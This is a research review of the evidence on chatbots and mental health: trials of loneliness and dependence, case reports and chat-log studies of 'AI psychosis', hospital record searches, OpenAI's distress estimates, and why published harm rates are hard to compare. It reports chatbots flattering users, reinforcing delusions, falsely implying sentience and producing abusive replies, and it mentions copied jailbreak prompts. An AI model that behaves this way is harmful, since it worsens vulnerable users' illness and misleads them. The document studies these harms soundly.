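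Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest experiment on these questions, a four-week trial with 981 US adults (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant a format and a type of conversation, and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants could decide how much longer to talk.

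| What varied | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice | Researchers, at random | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, for the same time spent |
| Personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice | Researchers, at random | People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose freely, for the same time spent |
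| Time spent each day | Participants | People who spent longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |

The last row attracts the most concern but provides the weakest evidence about cause. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that heavy users were lonelier to begin with. Changes during the trial could still explain the result. For example, someone who loses their job in the second week may become lonelier and also have more time to talk to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT has no effect on their loneliness.

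Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent when comparing voice and text, but the format itself affected how long people talked. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations make people more dependent, adjusting for time leaves out part of the harm that the voice does. The advantage of voice also faded among heavier users.

Diel and colleagues say the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, which doesn't match the trial's adjusted results. They also say their review found no randomised trials, although it includes this one.

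On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. The trial also provides little information about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, while some people talk to companion chatbots for hours.

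### Does distress come before dependence?

Following people over time can help show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI comes first. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI in spring 2022 and again that autumn. They tested whether depression and anxiety in spring predicted dependence in autumn, and the reverse, after accounting for each person's spring level of the problem being predicted.

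| Spring score | Autumn score | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

A link of 0.104 is modest. If two adolescents were equally dependent in spring but one was much more depressed (by one standard deviation), that one would score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn. The links from dependence to later mental health problems were much weaker, and the sample was large enough to make an effect of 0.1 in that direction unlikely. Huang and colleagues also found that distressed adolescents were somewhat more likely to use AI to escape their problems or feel less alone, and that these motives predicted later dependence.

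This study's questions were about AI in general, including service robots and voice assistants such as Siri, and the spring answers predate ChatGPT. It was therefore mostly not a study of chatbots built on large language models, although Diel and colleagues treat it as one. In early 2022 Siri could hardly hold a conversation, let alone act as a romantic partner, so a modern companion chatbot might well affect teenagers differently.

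The study also used a low threshold for dependence. It classed adolescents as dependent if their answers to five statements averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so someone who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would count. On this measure, 17% of adolescents were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn.

The trial and the adolescent study can both be right, because distress may lead people to use chatbots more, and heavy use may then make some of them lonelier. Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. The adolescent study is better evidence that distress comes first, while the trial involved the kind of chatbot people worry about. Neither study randomly assigned how much people used AI. Researchers could do so by recruiting people who already spend an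 hour or more a day with a companion chatbot and asking a random half to cut down for several months.

Suddenly cutting people off from a chatbot could also harm them. When the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, some of the 58 users in another study cited by Diel and colleagues compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Their grief suggests that they were strongly attached to it, but not that the attachment had harmed them before the shutdown.

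### Evidence that chatbots help

Some chatbots improve mental health, at least in the short term. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, describes possible benefits for depression and anxiety from Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots designed for mental health, but calls the evidence preliminary.

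A comparison with a waiting list shows that a chatbot can be better than no treatment, but not that it is as good as a therapist. For someone who can't afford a therapist, no treatment may be the realistic alternative. Studies of therapy chatbots seldom look for harm, and their results don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI, which weren't designed to treat anyone.

Even the chats of people who came to harm contain some good replies. In Moore and colleagues' study, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain after most of the suicidal messages, a response that can help in therapy. Diel and colleagues note that a bond with a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful and that some users find it valuable.

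### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when the person meets conflicting evidence. Journalists and some doctors use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions appear or get worse while someone is using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review for psychiatrists, points out that this isn't an established diagnosis.

The usual explanation of how chatbots could contribute to psychosis starts with sycophancy. Suppose a man mentions that his neighbours might be watching him, and the chatbot replies that his instincts are probably right. He returns the next day more certain and with more details. The chatbot bases its replies partly on what he has already written, so it treats the surveillance as fact and helps him work out who is behind it. A friend would probably have objected by then. Long nights of chatting could also leave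 him with less sleep and less contact with other people, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

The review's only test on psychosis supports the first part of this explanation. Yeung and colleagues simulated users whose messages became steadily more delusional. Chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when users only hinted at them than when users stated them openly. This is worrying because early delusions may be easy to mistake for ordinary curiosity.

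Mental illness can also lead people to use chatbots more. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of psychosis often look up their strange experiences online. Many now ask a chatbot instead, so heavy chatbot use can be an early sign of the illness.

### Case reports and chat logs

Case reports from 2026 show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way and suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages closely matched her delusions, but she also had a mild fever, a rapid heartbeat, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors investigated physical causes too.

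*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after his treatment had started, so the chatbot can't have caused the original illness, though it may have made recovery harder. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors saw the chatbot as one of several factors and not the primary cause. Pierre and colleagues describe a case that raises a similar question about whether the illness was new or already existed.

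Moore and colleagues studied the conversations themselves in much more detail. Their 19 users exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

- About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.
- In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was sentient.
- In 37.5%, it told users that they or their ideas had great significance.
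- More than 70% of its messages were sycophantic in some way, though this includes simply summarising what the user had said.

The language model's labels matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already devoted to a chatbot are also likely to send more messages overall and more romantic ones.

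*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, reports the results of a study that covered many messages but only 19 people. The researchers found many of these people through a support group and left out any logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than anyone else, or how often chatbot users become delusional.

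### What medical records show

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI in patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use seemed to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

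The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It became the subject of the delusion in six, and seemed to bring on symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. One case fit no category. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients who had used chatbots without apparent harm. The early stages of psychosis may therefore be a particularly risky time to talk to a chatbot. But doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes.

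In a similar Danish study, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Futurism, they found 181 mentions of chatbots in the notes. Moore and colleagues put the number of patients who may have been harmed at 38, or about 0.07%. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, but the researchers also counted possible cases of worsening mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

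The Danish rate is about five times the American one, partly because it covers more kinds of harm. Both rates are probably too low, because doctors can record chatbot use only if they know about it, and many don't ask. Neither study can show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

In the US study, 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. That period covered about 23 of the study's 40 months, so it would have included about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. GPT-4o may partly explain the excess. Bergson and colleagues also cite simulations in which it did especially badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions. But chatbots also gained users over these years, and doctors heard more about AI psychosis, so cases could have risen without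 GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week. The company can see far more conversations than any hospital can.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit suicidal thoughts) |
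| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's statement gives only percentages. Assuming 800 million weekly users, The Decoder estimated that about 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million fall into each of the other two groups. The categories overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some people more than once. Diel and colleagues describe the 0.15% as users with signs of severe distress, including delusions, but OpenAI uses that figure for suicidal planning and intent and counts delusions under the separate figure of 0.07%.

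The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, that adds about 500 people. The estimate would then be 0.095% instead of the true 0.05%, and more than half of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change considerably.

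Even perfect detection wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. With hundreds of millions of users, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any given week for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of them will tell ChatGPT. The figures show how many people might benefit from a good reply or suffer from a bad one. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know whether users got worse after certain replies, and how similar people fared without ChatGPT.

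Bergson and colleagues found that a chatbot seemed to worsen psychosis in 0.013% of patients over more than three years. They write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which measure something different: the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause.

### Suicide and the lawsuits

One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. News reports and lawsuits have linked other deaths to chatbots, including those of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI and a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. Chatbots could encourage suicide in some people and talk others out of it. No study covered here compares suicide rates among chatbot users with those of similar non-users, so chatbots' overall effect on the number of suicides is unknown.

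In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that include addiction, delusions and suicide. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant facts. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair, because a complaint presents one side's case and quotes the most damaging messages.

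The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how many people have been harmed. Families can sue only if they find the chats, and publicity about one case may lead others to come forward. But cases that go to trial could produce better evidence than most research has so far, because a court can obtain the complete chat history, medical records and testimony from people who knew the user. Moore and colleagues had the chats but mostly lacked diagnoses, and the hospital researchers had to work from diagnoses without seeing the chats.

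## Can the published rates of harm be compared or trusted?

Most published rates of chatbot harm can't be compared with one another because they are shares of different things. Many describe their underlying data reasonably well, but they are misleading when people read them as the chance that a chatbot will harm someone.

### Four percentages, four denominators

A rate's denominator is the total that it is a share of. Four figures from earlier sections each have a different one.

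| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | Toxic replies by Grok | Grok's replies in a sample of public threads on X | 366 replies |
| 0.90% | Messages in which a user mistreated a chatbot | All user messages in a set of English conversations | About 13,500 messages |
| 9.4% | Verbal abuse and hate by Replika | Harmful excerpts from screenshots that users posted on Reddit | 972 excerpts |
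| 0.15% | People with possible signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | About 1.2 million people |

The published rates of abuse for Replika (9.4%) and Grok (0.09%) aren't comparable. Replika's rate leaves out every harmless excerpt, and it falls to 2.7% when all the posted excerpts are counted. Even the 2.7% isn't comparable with Grok's rate, because Replika's users chose which conversations to post, whereas Migliarini and colleagues collected Grok's replies whether or not anyone found them interesting.

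The 0.90% figure describes what people did to chatbots, not how chatbots treat people. The 0.15% figure covers distress from any cause. It is a sixth of the 0.90% but represents about 90 times as many cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the 0.15% figure.

### From messages to people

A small share of messages can affect a large share of users. Suppose one in 1,000 of a companion chatbot's replies is abusive, and each of its 10 million users gets 20 replies a day. In 30 days, each user gets 600 replies, and the chatbot sends six million abusive ones. The number of people affected depends on how those abusive replies are spread among users.

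| How the abusive replies are spread | Share of users affected | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) | 4.5 million |
| In runs of 30 to the same user | 2% | 200,000 |

Abusive messages are likely to be somewhat clustered by user, because a user who sets up a hostile role-play will get many hostile replies. Thirty abusive messages could be much worse for one person than a single insult would be for each of thirty people.

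Researchers often can't tell which published rate is closer to the truth. In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, at least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. The share of users who sent flagged messages is unknown because the data has no user identifiers. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. Most of the jailbreak attempts were copies too, so the counts partly reflect how often people pasted a popular prompt.

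### What distorts the rates

Software that detects harmful text often lacks the context to judge it. Zeng and colleagues checked 76 messages that their word patterns had flagged as identity hate aimed at the chatbot, and found that only one was. Another set of patterns, meant to catch aggressive demands, also picked up harmless instructions to answer "yes or no". OpenAI's moderation labels were based on each message alone, so they couldn't reflect a story the user had started earlier.

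Researchers can correct for false alarms by checking samples, as they did for the 0.90% figure. Missed cases are harder to correct for, because researchers have to read many harmless messages to find a few harmful ones.

Selective posting can distort a rate even more. Suppose one in 1,000 replies is abusive, and users post one in ten abusive replies but only one in 1,000 ordinary ones. About 9% of the posted replies would then be abusive, roughly 90 times the true rate. Researchers can't correct for this because they don't know how often people post each kind of reply.

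Deleted posts usually lower the measured rate of harm, and may have lowered Grok's 0.09%. The problem will grow with time because Migliarini and colleagues, to protect privacy, published the posts' ID numbers instead of their text. Anyone repeating the study has to download the posts again and will miss any that have since disappeared.

Test prompts can differ from what people really type, and small differences matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes KaBLE, a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Some of its questions attribute a false belief to another person, while in others the user claims to hold one. The test also compares models released before and after GPT-4o (May 2024).

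| Whose false belief is it? | Accuracy of older models | Accuracy of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | 79% | 95% |
| The user's | 52.5% | 62.6% |

The newer models' error rate is 37% for beliefs that users state as their own and 5% for other people's beliefs, so a study that asked only about other people's beliefs would report the lower figure. The higher figure may be more relevant because real users often write in the first person.

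The table also shows that error rates can change by very different amounts when developers replace the models. The rate fell from 21% to 5% on other people's beliefs, but only from 47.5% to 37.4% on users' own beliefs. Readers therefore can't apply a standard discount to the figures in an old study. Even Zeng and colleagues' 2026 paper uses conversations from 2023, with models such as GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude.

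Even two current tests that both report a "hallucination rate" can produce very different figures. Stanford HAI reports rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on a test of summarising news articles, which gives the model the facts to work from. It reports rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models on a test of factual knowledge, which asks 6,000 questions in subjects such as law and health.

### Who holds the conversations?

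Companies hold nearly all private chatbot conversations, and outsiders have to make do with four incomplete substitutes.

| Source | What it contains | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat datasets | The text of conversations, from up to about 240,000 users | Many testers and short chats, few companion apps |
| Company disclosures | Percentages calculated from very large numbers of users | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
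| Donated conversations | Long chat histories from people who agree to share them, sometimes with interviews | Few people, often recruited because something went wrong |
| Incident databases | Cases from the news, courts and official notices | Dramatic, public and English-language cases |

Migliarini and colleagues compare their Grok data with three other public datasets, and none of the four comes from a companion app. WildChat has about 2.6 million messages from people using a public chatbot service. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zeng and colleagues used, has two million messages from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena. StudyChat covers only 203 users, all in an educational setting.

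The conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are also short, averaging 2.5 and 2.0 turns. Each dataset has fewer than 30 messages per user, even counting the chatbot's replies, while the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues analysed averaged about 20,600 messages each. A delusion that develops over months would be almost impossible to see in the public datasets, but donated logs like these can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are.

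Company data could show both, because a company can follow millions of accounts for years. Anthropic has published research on how people use Claude, using Clio, a tool designed to protect their privacy. But the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Effects after release are among the topics developers disclose least about.

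### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which human editors review. Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Cybernews counted 346 for 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes, according to TechRound. The totals probably differ because the editors keep adding older cases.

Cases of harmful chatbot conversations are a small part of the collection. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put nine of the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 in a group for chatbots and companions, and 11 of the 148 added from May to July in a similar group. Together, these are about 8% of the entries added in the six months.

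These counts are a poor guide to trends. At least eight of the 11 cases date from before 2026, and Atherton warns that the groups don't measure how often a harm occurs. Many cases in other groups also involve chatbots, such as one in which Grok wrongly called a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Judging by its title, one of the 11 cases is about an AI-generated video that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, not about a chatbot.

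An entry can also stand for one person or for many, so the number of entries can't be converted into a count of victims. Entry 1329 in Atherton's list covers Grok's sexualised pictures of real people on X, an episode that produced millions of images. Atherton's next list has a separate entry for pictures of one woman, Renée Good. Another entry covers a chatbot that insulted one user who wanted help with code. The numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, according to the AI Incident Database.

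The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. Automation lets it cover more languages and many more cases, but its entries can be odd. It classed a Finnish study of Replika users as an "AI incident", apparently because a news article reported the study's findings. Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), covers several deaths.

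Incident totals have risen partly because there is more AI news. The OECD monitor's page describes incidents as having fallen as a share of all AI news, while an OECD conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the share as stable. AI news is not an ideal denominator, because the risk to users depends on how much people use AI, and news coverage may grow faster or slower than use.

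Incident databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. Their chatbot entries include alleged help with planning attacks, for example, which a study of insults would not pick up.

### What access does the law give researchers?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

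Article 40 of the act lets researchers request non-public data from designated services. A national regulator must first approve the researchers, and their project must concern serious risks to society in the EU or how the company addresses those risks. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

This could greatly improve the evidence. Researchers could ask OpenAI how many users account for a given number of flagged messages, for instance, or how often its detector is wrong. They will probably find it harder to get the text of private conversations, which can contain medical and sexual details. The duties didn't yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026, so nobody had tested how much OpenAI would have to hand over.

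The law also leaves out services with fewer than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. A companion app with two million users could harm a much larger share of its users than ChatGPT does and still not have to share data under Article 40. Separate laws in the EU and California require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but these reports don't give researchers the ordinary conversations they need to calculate a rate.

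### Who is missing from the data?

English dominates almost every source. Zeng and colleagues left out about 22% of the million conversations available to them because their word patterns work only in English. Diel and colleagues' review of mental health harms found only English-language articles.

Chatbots often perform worse in languages other than English. Stanford HAI describes a Slovenian reasoning test on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. On an Arabic test, a model developed in the region beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests measure ability and not harm, but a chatbot that misunderstands a question is more likely to give a wrong answer. Consistent with this, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English.

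Children are missing from the data because researchers need extra safeguards to study them and because many children use services that are officially closed to them. None of the four rates at the start of this section is broken down by age, and the national survey of American teenagers starts at 13. Of the 32 conceptual articles in Diel and colleagues' review, only one discusses how chatbots might affect children's social and emotional development. An 11-year-old reportedly saw sexual and violent content on Character.AI in a case that the AI Incident Database dates to June 2024 but did not add until mid-2026.

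Countries outside North America and Western Europe appear in the data less often than their use of chatbots would suggest. Nigerian politics was among the ten most common topics in the Grok threads, yet Migliarini and colleagues describe X's users as mostly English-speaking and Western. They publish a single toxicity rate, 0.09%, for all users, so readers can't tell whether Grok was more often toxic in Nigerian threads than in American ones.

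Atherton's work on Kosovo suggests how much goes unrecorded. After reports of AI-made election videos there, he searched past local news for cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Nearly all involve faked videos or images, which leave public traces. A similar search for harmful chatbot conversations would find far fewer cases, because most such conversations stay private unless the user or a relative tells someone.
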